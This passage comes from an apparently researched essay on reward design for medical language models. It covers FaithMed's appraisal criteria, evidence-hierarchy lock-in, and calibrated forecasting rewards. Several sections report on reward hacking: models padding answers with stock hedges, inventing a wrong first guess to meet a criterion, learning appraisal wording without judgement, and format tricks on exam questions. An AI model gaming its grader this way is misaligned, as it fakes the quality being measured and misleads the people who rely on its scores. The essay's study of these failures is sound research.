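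FaithMed rewards both the appraisal of evidence and the final answer, but gives the answer most of the weight. If an exam's answer key is out of date, a response that appraises the evidence well and reaches a different answer still scores lower than one that matches the key.

### What the training achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on seven sets of medical questions, three of which were not used in training. They also scored the models' reasoning out of 100 on the five dimensions.

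| Result | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with search but no training | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Accuracy, rewarded for right answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy, FaithMed | 47.8% | 61.2% |
| Appraise score, before training | 23.5 | 26.1 |
| Appraise score, FaithMed | 44.9 | 48.5 |

Adding the criteria raised accuracy by 6.8 and 4.7 points over rewarding right answers alone, a surprisingly large effect for a term with so little weight. In the larger model, more than half of the total gain came from one test, MedCalc-Bench, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. That test asks for medical calculations, where finding the right formula helps far more than weighing conflicting studies. On a set of general health questions, the larger model did slightly worse with the criteria than with the reward for right answers alone.

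The Appraise scores nearly doubled, and the larger trained model matched DeepSeek-R1, a much bigger model whose reasoning had helped shape the criteria. When Zhang and colleagues removed the Appraise criteria from the smaller model's reward, its Appraise score fell by about nine points, so rewarding these criteria does seem to produce the behavior they describe. But the trained models still failed about half of the checks. The scores are also based on the criteria used in training, so a higher score shows that the model satisfies the judge more often, which may or may not mean that it appraises evidence better.

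### What counts as good appraisal

Zhang and colleagues' three Appraise criteria do not rank study types. The first requires the model to report each passage accurately, including whether it describes a cause or only an association. The second requires it to name any conflict between passages, and the third requires it to say when the search has not found an answer.

Under these criteria, the cautious and the mechanism-weighing answers about zelvarin could both earn full marks, because each can report the trial, the health records and the laboratory work accurately and still reach a different conclusion. FaithMed's Appraise score therefore favors neither GRADE nor EBM+. But the model also loses no marks under Appraise for basing its advice on a single case report, as long as it quotes the report correctly.

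One criterion under Apply builds in a view about whom to trust by rewarding the model for explaining why it relied on the most direct or authoritative source. The examples of good reasoning include preferring vaccination guidance from the CDC, the US public health agency, to a broad background article.

That example soon became outdated. During 2025 the CDC stopped recommending COVID vaccination for all healthy children, while the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended it for every child aged 6 to 23 months. In December the CDC stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns and left the decision to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative. The academy kept the old advice. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for every child from 17 to 11, and the academy published its own, longer schedule.

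The criterion's example ranks the CDC only above a general article, so on a fair reading it doesn't tell the model to prefer the CDC to the academy. But a model asked about hepatitis B in newborns now has two authorities to choose between, and the criterion gives it no basis for choosing except their standing. Using the CDC as the judge's example of authority may tip the choice toward the agency. The library's guideline collection also dates from 2023, so any CDC advice in it predates the split, and the model might cite the agency for a position it has since dropped.

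### Hedges and second thoughts

Two of the Assess criteria reward the appearance of good judgement more than its substance. The criterion for calibrated uncertainty checks for at least one explicit hedge when the evidence is weak, such as a remark that only limited data support the conclusion. A model could meet it by adding the same cautious sentence to every answer. Forecasters use "calibrated" more strictly. If a calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 claims, about 70 should be true. Checking this requires many claims with known answers, so a judge can't do it by looking for a hedge in one answer.

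The other criterion is meant to discourage the model from settling on an answer too early. To meet it, the model must name a tempting first guess, give the clue that counts against it, and move to a better answer. A model that was right from the start, for good reasons, has no wrong guess to abandon, so it could gain by inventing one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims. Scores for Assess remained low, at 17.5 and 19.1.

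### The criteria that disappeared

Zhang and colleagues wrote 26 criteria with help from clinicians, then reduced them to 15. They collected 300 pieces of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model, and had a language model score each one. They merged criteria whose scores were closely correlated (above 0.70 in either direction), rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed any that the teacher met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. After three rounds nothing more needed changing, and a medical expert made the final edits.

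Dropping rarely met criteria makes sense as engineering. If each of eight attempts has a 3% chance of meeting a criterion, all eight will fail it about 78% of the time, and the model then learns nothing about that criterion from comparing them.

As a side effect, the teacher's habits limit what the student can be rewarded for, though this is an inference that Zhang and colleagues did not test. Suppose a clinician had proposed the criterion "checks whether the trial gave the treatment early enough for it to work", which would catch the folic acid trial that started too late. Reasoning about exam questions would rarely meet this criterion, because few exam questions require it, so it would be dropped for being uncommon even though nobody had judged it wrong. A question about when follow-up began in an observational study could be dropped for the same reason.

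The threshold favours whatever the teacher already does, rather than GRADE or EBM+ in particular. The expert who made the final edits could have restored a valuable criterion, and some of the eleven lost criteria had been merged with others. But a developer who wanted to reward an unusual way of appraising evidence would have to exempt it from the threshold or first show the teacher examples of it.

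### What other systems treat as correct

Other researchers reward medical models for using evidence well but define "well" differently. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) checks each reasoning step against medical sources. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards diagnoses that follow from the patient's record. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria that doctors have corrected. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a test, not a training method, but it has a similar structure and other developers use it as a target.

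| System | What it treats as correct | Where study design comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | Steps that agree with retrieved guidelines and reference texts | Only through the panels that wrote the guidelines |
| EvidenceRL | Diagnoses that match the hospital's codes and follow from the record or retrieved text | Nowhere |
| ProMedical | Answers that meet a language model's criteria, as corrected by doctors | Wherever a criterion happens to mention it |
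| HealthBench | Answers that meet criteria written by doctors | Wherever a criterion happens to mention it |

Med-PRM comes closest of the four to rewarding current opinion. Its reward model gives each step a probability of being correct, and *MedPRMBench* (2026), a later test of such models, counts a step as correct at 50% or more. If the guideline on zelvarin is among the retrieved documents, the step "zelvarin keeps patients out of hospital" should score well. A step that calls the trial too small may score badly, even though it is true, because the guideline supports the drug. But Yun and colleagues keep the documents outside the model, so a developer can replace an old guideline and score the steps again, whereas an exam key has no such source to update.

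EvidenceRL rewards the support for a conclusion more than the conclusion itself. Tamo and colleagues give one point for a readable format, up to one for matching the diagnoses the hospital recorded, and up to two for grounding. A separate language model scores grounding by estimating the probability that a passage implies the model's reasoning and subtracting the probability that the passage contradicts it. A model with the wrong diagnoses but fully supported reasoning can therefore earn 3 points (1 + 0 + 2), while one with the right diagnoses but reasoning that the record contradicts earns 2 (1 + 1 + 0). Under FaithMed's reward, the model with the right answer would nearly always score higher.

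The share of a small Llama model's diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6% on a test of 1,000 intensive-care patients with heart disease. The patient's record is usually the right evidence to consult for a diagnosis. If the same reward were applied to claims about treatment, it would not depend on the quality of the evidence, because a careless study reporting that zelvarin works implies that claim just as firmly as a large trial does.

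Rewarding a model for supported statements could also teach it to say only vague things, which are easy to support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes training with a similar reward, includes a check for this. The trained model named 2.3 specific medical items per sentence, against 2.1 for a version rewarded only for its final answers, so by this measure it hadn't become vaguer. But a model can name a drug without making a definite claim about it, so the count would miss a model that hedged every sentence.

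### Doctors' criteria

In HealthBench, 262 doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for harmful content, and a model's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. Geng and colleagues object that a model can make up for a dangerous statement by being helpful elsewhere.

Suppose an answer about zelvarin can earn 10 points for explaining the evidence, 6 for asking about other medicines and 4 for plain language, but loses 8 for telling the patient to stop another heart drug without seeing a doctor. An answer that does all four scores 12/20, or 0.60, while one that only explains the evidence scores 10/20, or 0.50. HealthBench's rule therefore ranks the dangerous answer higher. ProMedical's rule ranks the safe answer higher because it compares safety violations before anything else.

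A strict veto is sensible when everyone agrees about the danger, but riskier when the danger is a matter of opinion. In the 1980s, many doctors would have considered it unsafe to leave frequent extra heartbeats untreated after a heart attack. If they had written that down as a safety violation, even excellent reasoning about the lack of a trial could not have made up for the lost marks.

Geng and colleagues had a language model draft the criteria and doctors correct them in batches of 500, until 96.4% passed. Another model then judged the answers and matched human experts 93.2% of the time. On a separate test set, the doctors who applied the criteria agreed with one another with a weighted kappa of 0.88. That is far better agreement than most GRADE raters reach, but the task was easier because the doctors only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion was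 right.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, build official positions into a reward model more directly. They trained it on good, medium and poor answers to each question. A language model that could consult authoritative guidelines wrote the good answers, and the researchers made the poor ones by adding flaws to other answers, such as leaving out a drug interaction. The model they then trained with this reward model scored 62.7 out of 100 on HealthBench, 45% above the model they started with. Such a training set has no obvious place for an answer that departs from a guideline for sound reasons.

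### Rules for general-purpose models

Many people put medical questions to general-purpose models, whose developers publish broad principles instead of medical criteria. In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence where it leads, and accepts that this can take the courage to disagree with experts. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe significant views in proportion to the evidence behind them, and to state the consensus clearly where the evidence overwhelmingly favours one position.

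On hepatitis B vaccination for newborns, both documents point towards comparing the reasons behind the two schedules, which is better advice than counting the authorities behind each. But neither document ranks randomised trials above health records or explains how much weight to give a laboratory finding. A model that follows the evidence on zelvarin still needs a way to weigh it, and will have to learn one from the medical texts it was trained on and from whatever its raters happened to reward.

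## Does rewarding the method lock in less than rewarding the conclusion?

Suppose two developers train copies of the same model on medical questions. The first rewards agreement with current guidelines, and the second rewards correct GRADE ratings. Both then keep their rewards unchanged for ten years while medicine changes. No one seems to have published this comparison, even over a shorter period. Zhang and colleagues compared rewards for appraisal steps with rewards for right answers, but the answer key to their exam never changed. Zeng and colleagues studied guidelines that had changed but did not train a model on either reward.

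The comparison therefore rests mostly on argument, and only some of the steps are backed by measurements. By that argument, the grading reward does better for treatments that eventually get a large trial. For other treatments, a guideline reward may do better if someone keeps its labels up to date.

Rewards based almost entirely on conclusions already exist. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for matching the American College of Radiology's judgment on whether a scan is appropriate. Other systems reward both method and conclusion. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a single reward for a liver-cancer model, based on accuracy, interpretability, consistency with guidelines and use of clinical evidence. *Med-R³* (2025) includes a traditional evidence hierarchy among the concepts behind its training, with cohort studies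 third, case-control studies fourth and expert opinion last.

### Four events

The table shows both rewards for zelvarin across four events. The grading reward here comes from a checker that applies GRADE to whatever studies a question contains, so it is less strict than the rubric in the first example.

| Event | Reward for matching the guideline | Reward for a correct GRADE rating |
|---|---|---|
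| A large trial finds that zelvarin has no effect | Favours the drug until someone changes the label | Favours a high rating for the new finding once a question includes the trial |
| Researchers confirm the mechanism in patients but run no new trial | Changes only if the panel changes its advice and someone updates the label | Stays at low, because GRADE has no rule for raising it |
| New health records show a relative risk of 0.40 | Changes only if the panel changes its advice and someone updates the label | Rises to moderate under the large-effect rule, if the study is sound |
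| GRADE's developers change a rule | Changes drug by drug, as panels regrade the evidence | Goes out of date for every affected drug at once, until someone updates the checker |

The table is based entirely on argument. For the large trial, measurements suggest that neither model's answers would change as cleanly as its reward. When a new guideline replaced old advice outright, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely recognised the change in 94.5% of cases but fully adopted it in its answer in only 41.1%. Telling the model to put the updated evidence first reduced outdated content from 5.9% of all answers to 4.3%, but hardly changed how often it adopted a revision in full. Two clinicians checked 300 of its answers and found that 144 had adopted the revision incompletely and that 61 of those were clinically wrong. Training on a grading reward might improve these figures,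 but nobody has tested that.

The grading reward also helps only if the model finds the new trial. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents can make a model give wrong answers to questions it gets right without them. Models did almost perfectly on medical reversals settled years before their training, and much worse on recent ones. A model that retrieves only the old zelvarin studies can grade them perfectly and still give the old advice.

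When the only new evidence is about mechanisms, the grading reward is less flexible than the reward for matching a guideline panel's conclusions, because it can't reflect either good or bad news about a mechanism. If researchers found that a second hormone takes over from the one zelvarin blocks, the rating would stay low, although a doctor would have good reason to expect less from the drug. A guideline panel could act on either kind of news. But many panels use GRADE themselves, so rewarding a model for matching their conclusions also brings in some of GRADE's approach to evidence.

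The strong observational effect is a better case for the grading reward, because GRADE has a rule for it. But in the earlier example of immortal time bias, a drug that did nothing had a relative risk of 0.38. A careful GRADE rater would catch the risk of bias, whereas a simple automatic checker might consider only the relative risk and miss it.

A revised method causes trouble whether the reward is for the method or the conclusion, because the tests by Zeng and colleagues suggest that models handle regraded evidence badly. Models can also overcorrect. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* gives the example of a liver-cancer guideline that redefined who is at high risk but left the next steps after normal screening results unchanged. A model that has learned only that the guideline changed may wrongly change its answer about those next steps.

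### What leaving out the mechanism costs

Bayes' rule can put a price on each method. Suppose that a doctor gives zelvarin even odds of working before seeing any evidence. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the finding is if the drug works than if it doesn't. Say the ratios are 1.5 for the small trial, 3 for the health records and 4 for the mechanism, and that the three findings are independent. Then

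odds that the drug works = 1 × 1.5 × 3 × 4 = 18 to 1

| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, health records and mechanism | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Trial and health records | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Trial only | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

If these ratios are right, a method that ignores the mechanism puts the probability 13 percentage points too low, and one that counts only trials puts it 35 points too low.

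Now suppose the mechanism's true ratio is 1, meaning that laboratory findings like this one turn up as often for drugs that fail as for drugs that work. The rule against laboratory evidence looked wasteful earlier, but here it gives the right answer, 82%. The doctor who says 95% is overconfident. Out of 100 such drugs, about 18 would fail, but this doctor would expect only about 5 failures.

In this example, counting the mechanism as 4 is closer to the truth than ignoring it only if the true ratio is above 2. At exactly 2, a doctor who counts it gets odds twice as high as they should be, and a doctor who ignores it gets odds half what they should be. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio across many treatments. It surely differs between a five-link story about heart failure and a gene-editing therapy that repairs a known mutation, so a single rule for all mechanisms is bound to be wrong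 for some of them.

The mistake doesn't always affect treatment. A doctor who would prescribe zelvarin when more than 70% sure will prescribe it at both 82% and 95%. For a drug with nasty side effects, the doctor might want to be 90% sure, and then the choice of method determines whether the patient gets it.

### Why method lock-in may be milder

Rewarding a model for how it grades evidence leaves its conclusions free to change. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model recommends zelvarin, so a large trial can shift the model's advice in either direction without anyone changing the reward.

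This assumes that a model trained to follow a good procedure will also reach good answers, which isn't guaranteed. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for following the decision paths in clinical guidelines brought modest gains. It describes a "path-answer gap", in which a model learns to follow the right path without getting the final answer right more often, and attributes part of the difficulty to rewarding a single path when several may be valid. Zhang and colleagues' rewards for appraisal did raise accuracy, but the two results don't contradict each other.

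Another advantage is that GRADE's rules are public, so critics can challenge them. A reward model fitted to raters' choices is harder to challenge, and it can become outdated when raters change their views. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tested models of individuals' moral preferences and found significantly more errors for participants whose preferences were unstable. A medical reward model would presumably also make more errors for a rater who came to accept the EBM+ view of mechanisms.

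Third, a single revision can correct many answers. Suppose a developer uses a GRADE checker to label 20,000 questions, 6,000 of which depend on observational studies. If GRADE's starting level for such studies changes, the developer changes one rule, reruns the checker and retrains the model. With a guideline reward, someone has to find and correct the labels drug by drug.

In practice, many medical rubrics don't work this way. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes a method that gives each open-ended question its own rubric, which stays fixed during training. The developers filtered the rubric items against the case report behind each question, and a senior medical student checked a sample of 130 rubrics. If thousands of these rubrics shared an assumption about laboratory evidence, no single edit would correct it, and a reviewer reading them one at a time might never notice the pattern.

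Building the criteria by consensus among generators doesn't solve this problem, because generators that learned from the same textbooks will probably agree on the same mistakes. *ConRub-Med* (2026) built its criteria this way, and two medical experts rated them as more clinically relevant than those from a single generator. But the paper also warns that errors in the criteria can become training signals.

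### Why it may be worse

Errors in a grading reward tend to bias the model in one direction. If the true ratio for mechanisms is usually 4 and the reward treats it as 1, the model will be too doubtful about every drug supported partly by a mechanism. Errors in a guideline reward vary more in direction, since one outdated label may support a useless drug and another may count against a good one.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation. If each drug's error has mean zero and a standard deviation of s, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error across n drugs has a standard deviation of

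s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If s is 13 percentage points and n is 100, the average error is typically about 1.3 points when the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), about 9 points when ρ = 0.5, and 13 points when all the errors are the same. If a health service followed the model's advice on 100 drugs, its mistakes would roughly cancel out in the first case and add up in the last. Even when mistakes cancel out overall, a patient can still get the wrong drug because of one bad label. Guideline errors are also not fully independent, since panels share training, methods and fashions.

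Critics of method lock-in also argue that evidence excluded by a rule can't reveal the rule's mistakes. If the model gives laboratory findings no weight, even a strong laboratory finding won't show that such findings deserve weight.

This argument is strong but incomplete, because trials can still expose the mistake. Suppose the model gives 100 drugs an 82% chance of working, and large trials later find that 95 of them work. If 82% had been right, the number of successes would typically have been within about 4 of 82, so 95 would be very unlikely. With only ten drugs, getting 9 or 10 successes instead of 8 could easily be due to chance. Across many drugs, errors in the same direction are easier to detect than scattered ones, provided somebody records the model's predictions and waits for the trials.

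But the trials may never take place, because a company or research council that reads "low certainty" may decide that the drug isn't worth testing. The rule would then have prevented the only evidence that could have corrected it. No study has shown that a model's ratings have this effect.

People do misread such ratings, as the reception of Cochrane's mask review showed. Reading "low certainty" as "does not work" is a mistake, because in the Bayesian example, evidence that GRADE would rate low still left an 82% chance that the drug works. GRADE's standard wording is meant to prevent this mistake. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the verbs: a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low.

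It is unclear how much the wording helps. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports two randomised trials, one in Norway and one in the United States, that tested ways to describe a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID. Plain language about the uncertainty doubled the odds that readers would understand that too little was known (odds ratio 2.05, confidence interval 1.17 to 3.57). GRADE's language had no clear effect (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28). Nearly all the benefit of plain language came from the American trial, so even that result is uncertain. The question also tested whether readers noticed the uncertainty, not whether they mistook it for proof that glasses don't work.

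If these worries are right, a model that gives technically correct GRADE ratings could still mislead many readers in the same way. A developer could reward plain explanations alongside the ratings, but the model would then have to learn what the ratings mean as well as how to phrase them.

### Learning the wording without the judgement

Training can teach a model the language of appraisal more easily than the judgement behind it. Suppose a rubric awards marks for explaining that a trial was too small. Training then makes sentences like "the trial was too small to settle the matter" more common. If the judge never checks the number of patients, the model may write this about a trial with 8,000 of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure does not.

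In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubric rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and used three of the best available models as a reference panel. At regular intervals, they took the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

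The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer hadn't said, and accepted a related idea in place of the right one. A judge using a grading rubric could easily make the same mistakes. It might accept "the evidence is limited" when the rubric requires the reason it is limited, or accept any mention of bias when the rubric requires a discussion of confounding by frailty.

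A stronger judge doesn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel members compare the model before and after training with that judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when it could see the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it couldn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

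Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused this by rewarding what is easy to list. The rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on avoiding faults or getting facts right. They say their evidence for this explanation is only correlational. They also trained each version only once, and their panel consists of models, which may share blind spots. The zelvarin grading rubric is similarly lopsided, with three criteria for what to include and one for what to leave out.

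Models can also hack rewards for conclusions. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, address two ways models do this on multiple-choice medical questions. Some put the answer in the space meant for reasoning, and others write their reasoning outside it. They subtract points for text that resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and report better-formatted reasoning with less hacking. But a model could avoid those phrases and still not reason, and the penalty doesn't test whether the reasoning led to the answer.

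Too much weight on evidence can also make a model overly cautious. In *MedAgent-R1*, doubling the weight on faithfulness to sources from its best value raised the faithfulness score from 82.6 to 86.2, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1% and the model began to hedge. The loss in accuracy is small, but a doctor might well have thought the hedged answers more careful.

Other results are more encouraging. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward once, froze it, and checked it against the true answer for all 25,600 responses in each training run. Over 100 training steps, the average reward never rose above the model's real accuracy. An independent clinician who read answers from the heart model trained by Ahmadi and colleagues judged 61% clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. So neither a frozen reward nor a medical rubric necessarily leads to reward hacking. But the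 questions in the frozen-reward study had an answer key, and no such key exists for how much a laboratory finding should count.

The lack of an answer key also makes it hard to tell hacking from method lock-in. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a common way to detect hacking, in which a second, stronger judge regrades the answers and researchers look for a gap between the scores. If both judges learned the traditional hierarchy from the same medical texts, they would agree that laboratory evidence counts for nothing, and there would be no gap even if they were wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give the judge a known bias and watch for when the model starts to exploit it. Doing the same with a bias about evidence would be a direct way to study method lock-in.

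Some models may have little judgement for training to build on. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 openly available models to grade the evidence behind single-sentence medical claims. The typical model chose the right one of four grades 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A simple statistical tool applied to the models' internal activity was right 47% of the time, so the models contained some information that their answers didn't reflect.

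Most of that information concerned wording. A tool given only the words of a claim could recover much of it, and what the tool learned from two grading systems did not carry over to a third. A model rewarded for correct grades might therefore learn which phrases usually go with which grade in one system. The test was hard because the models were given no studies and most of the "correct" grades came from an automatic score for each trial. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, and today's leading models may do better.

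### When users learn from the model

Both kinds of lock-in could grow stronger if doctors learn from the model and the model then learns from doctors. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, is the main study of such loops. It combines a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations with chatbots.

In the mathematical model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each user keeps taking new measurements of it. Users tell an AI adviser what they believe, and the adviser combines their beliefs. Each user then treats the result as independent evidence, even though it already contains their own opinion. The user counts that opinion twice and reports it back with more confidence, and the next round repeats the mistake.

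Whether the group recovers depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Write λ₁ for the adviser's trust in each user and λ₂ for each user's trust in the adviser, where 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. With N − 1 users, the group is certain never to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, the group still finds the truth when trust is 0.1 on both sides, which gives exactly 1, but never does when trust is 0.11, which gives 1.21. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to put less trust in each source as the group grows, which makes this low threshold less alarming. Their model also assumes users never notice they are hearing their own opinions.

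In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted, on four controversial topics from an online forum. The authority saw everyone's beliefs and summarised them. On every topic, opinions that began spread across the range ended up bunched near one extreme. No new facts arrived during the simulation, so it can't show whether a large trial would have broken the agreement. Qiu and colleagues suggest that later simulations test this.

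The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of more than 800,000 exchanges over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred.

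The study didn't concern medicine or compare rewards for conclusions with rewards for methods, so applying it to zelvarin extends its argument. Opinions can also become less varied and more accurate at the same time, as they would if doctors all stopped prescribing a useless drug.

The mathematical model suggests one difference between rewarding a method and rewarding a conclusion. In it, users keep measuring the world for themselves, and those measurements pull them back to the truth when trust is low enough. Doctors have a similar check on conclusions, because researchers keep running drug trials and some of the results contradict accepted practice. The equivalent check on methods would be comparisons of early evidence with later trials, but almost no such comparisons exist for evidence of mechanisms. A generation of doctors who learned from an AI model that laboratory findings count for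 nothing would therefore have little evidence to correct that belief.

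## What could be rewarded instead?

Developers have options beyond guideline and GRADE labels. They can change what the model has to state, what they compare the statement with, or how long they keep a scoring rule.

### Name the method, then give a probability

A model could answer the zelvarin question in two parts: "The certainty is low under GRADE. I put the chance that the drug reduces admissions at 80%." A checker would compare the rating with GRADE's rules, and the model's developer would score the probability separately when a result arrives. If GRADE's rules later change, the statement about certainty is still true of the old version. A doctor who sees "80%" next to "low certainty" may also be less likely to conclude that the drug doesn't work.

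Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, show how to train a model to state its confidence honestly. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best by reporting a confidence of p, which earns p² on average. It therefore scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that likelihood accurately. A logarithmic penalty, which forecasters also use, would not always reward this. A model whose best answer had a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31 with it, but could score 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

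Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On other kinds of questions, its gap was still large, at 0.21 compared with 0.46. Two later methods build on the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the stated confidence directly, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

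The developer has to be careful about what the confidence refers to. If the answer key contains GRADE ratings, a model that is "70% sure of low" has learned to predict what a GRADE rater would write, not whether zelvarin works. The probability that zelvarin works must be scored against a separate outcome. Otherwise, the model might learn to attach a fixed probability to each rating, such as 50% for every "low", which would add nothing to the rating. Even if the rating and the probability are both good, someone must explain to the doctor why "low certainty" and 80% don't contradict each other.

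### Keep the disagreement between methods

A GRADE rater who worries about the trials of the modified interferon used against hepatitis C would rate the certainty of its benefit as moderate, while an EBM+ reviewer would call the benefit established. Suppose a developer gives an answer one point under each method whose verdict it reports correctly, then averages the two scores. "Moderate" and "established" would each earn 0.5. If the developer gives GRADE slightly more weight, strong training could push a model that gives one verdict at a time to choose GRADE's nearly always, just as a 51% majority of raters can.

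The developer could instead use the lower of the two scores as the reward. Both short answers would then score zero. An answer would get full marks if it reported moderate certainty under GRADE and an established benefit under EBM+, and explained that the methods differ on whether evidence about the antiviral mechanism can make up for flaws in the trials. A doctor who reads this can see which step is in dispute. For zelvarin, the two methods lead to similar ratings, low under GRADE and speculative under EBM+, so the doctor doesn't have to choose between them.

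In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary reward training can leave a model with most of its probability on a single answer, and they propose training it to reason about a distribution of answers. To apply this to evidence hierarchies, a developer would have to extend it from several answers to several ways of appraising evidence.

This design needs every question labeled under every method. Since GRADE raters agree only moderately, some of the apparent disagreement between methods would come from the raters. Someone must also choose the methods. Three methods closely related to GRADE could be mistaken for three independent assessments, or a method that accepts testimonials could get as much space as one that doesn't.

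### Reward forecasts

A developer can also ask what the next large study will find and wait for the result. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

cost = (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the result comes true and 0 if it doesn't

| Forecast | Cost if the result comes true | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
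| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 |

The honest forecast has the lowest average penalty. "Low certainty" can't be entered in the table until someone gives it a probability, so until then no trial result can count against it.

Developers who reward accurate forecasts don't have to settle the dispute about mechanisms. In the earlier example, a doctor who gave the zelvarin mechanism too much weight said 95% when only 82% of such drugs worked. That error adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to the average penalty. Ignoring a mechanism that deserved the weight, and saying 82% when 95% was right, would add the same amount. Over enough drugs, the more accurate way of weighing mechanisms will score better. But it would take about 140 drugs for the expected gap in average score between forecasts of 95% and 82% to reach twice its standard error, and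 each drug needs a large trial.

Averaging the scores can also hide what matters to patients. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a test in which half the questions have even odds and half concern events with a 5% chance. If a forecaster who had been quoting the base rates learned to predict the rare events perfectly, the average Brier score would improve by only 0.024. Predicting the even-odds questions perfectly would improve it by 0.125. Forecasts of rare side effects would likewise have little influence on the average, so a developer should score them separately.

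### Can models forecast results?

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest test of this reward. It uses 96,000 forecasting questions built from published biology, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability.

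Two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time. Yet their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because their probabilities were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of a much smaller model on scores that reward honest probabilities. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked true hypotheses above false ones 82% of the time.

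They also measured how far each new result moved a model's odds, which gives the model's own likelihood ratio for that result. Before training, the small model's shifts were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. One trained version's shifts were close to the right size. The dispute about mechanisms lacks this kind of measurement, though here it covers experiments on cells and genetic associations, not treatments for patients. On the drug questions, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. But "too little" is judged against biologists' ranking of the evidence by relevance, which is another evidence hierarchy. The team works for the company that built the trained models, but the team has released its data and code.

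Forecasting clinical trials is harder. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) run a public contest to forecast randomised drug trials whose results have not yet been published. They search the web for leaked results and drop any trial that has them. When they checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, the only possible leak they found was a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

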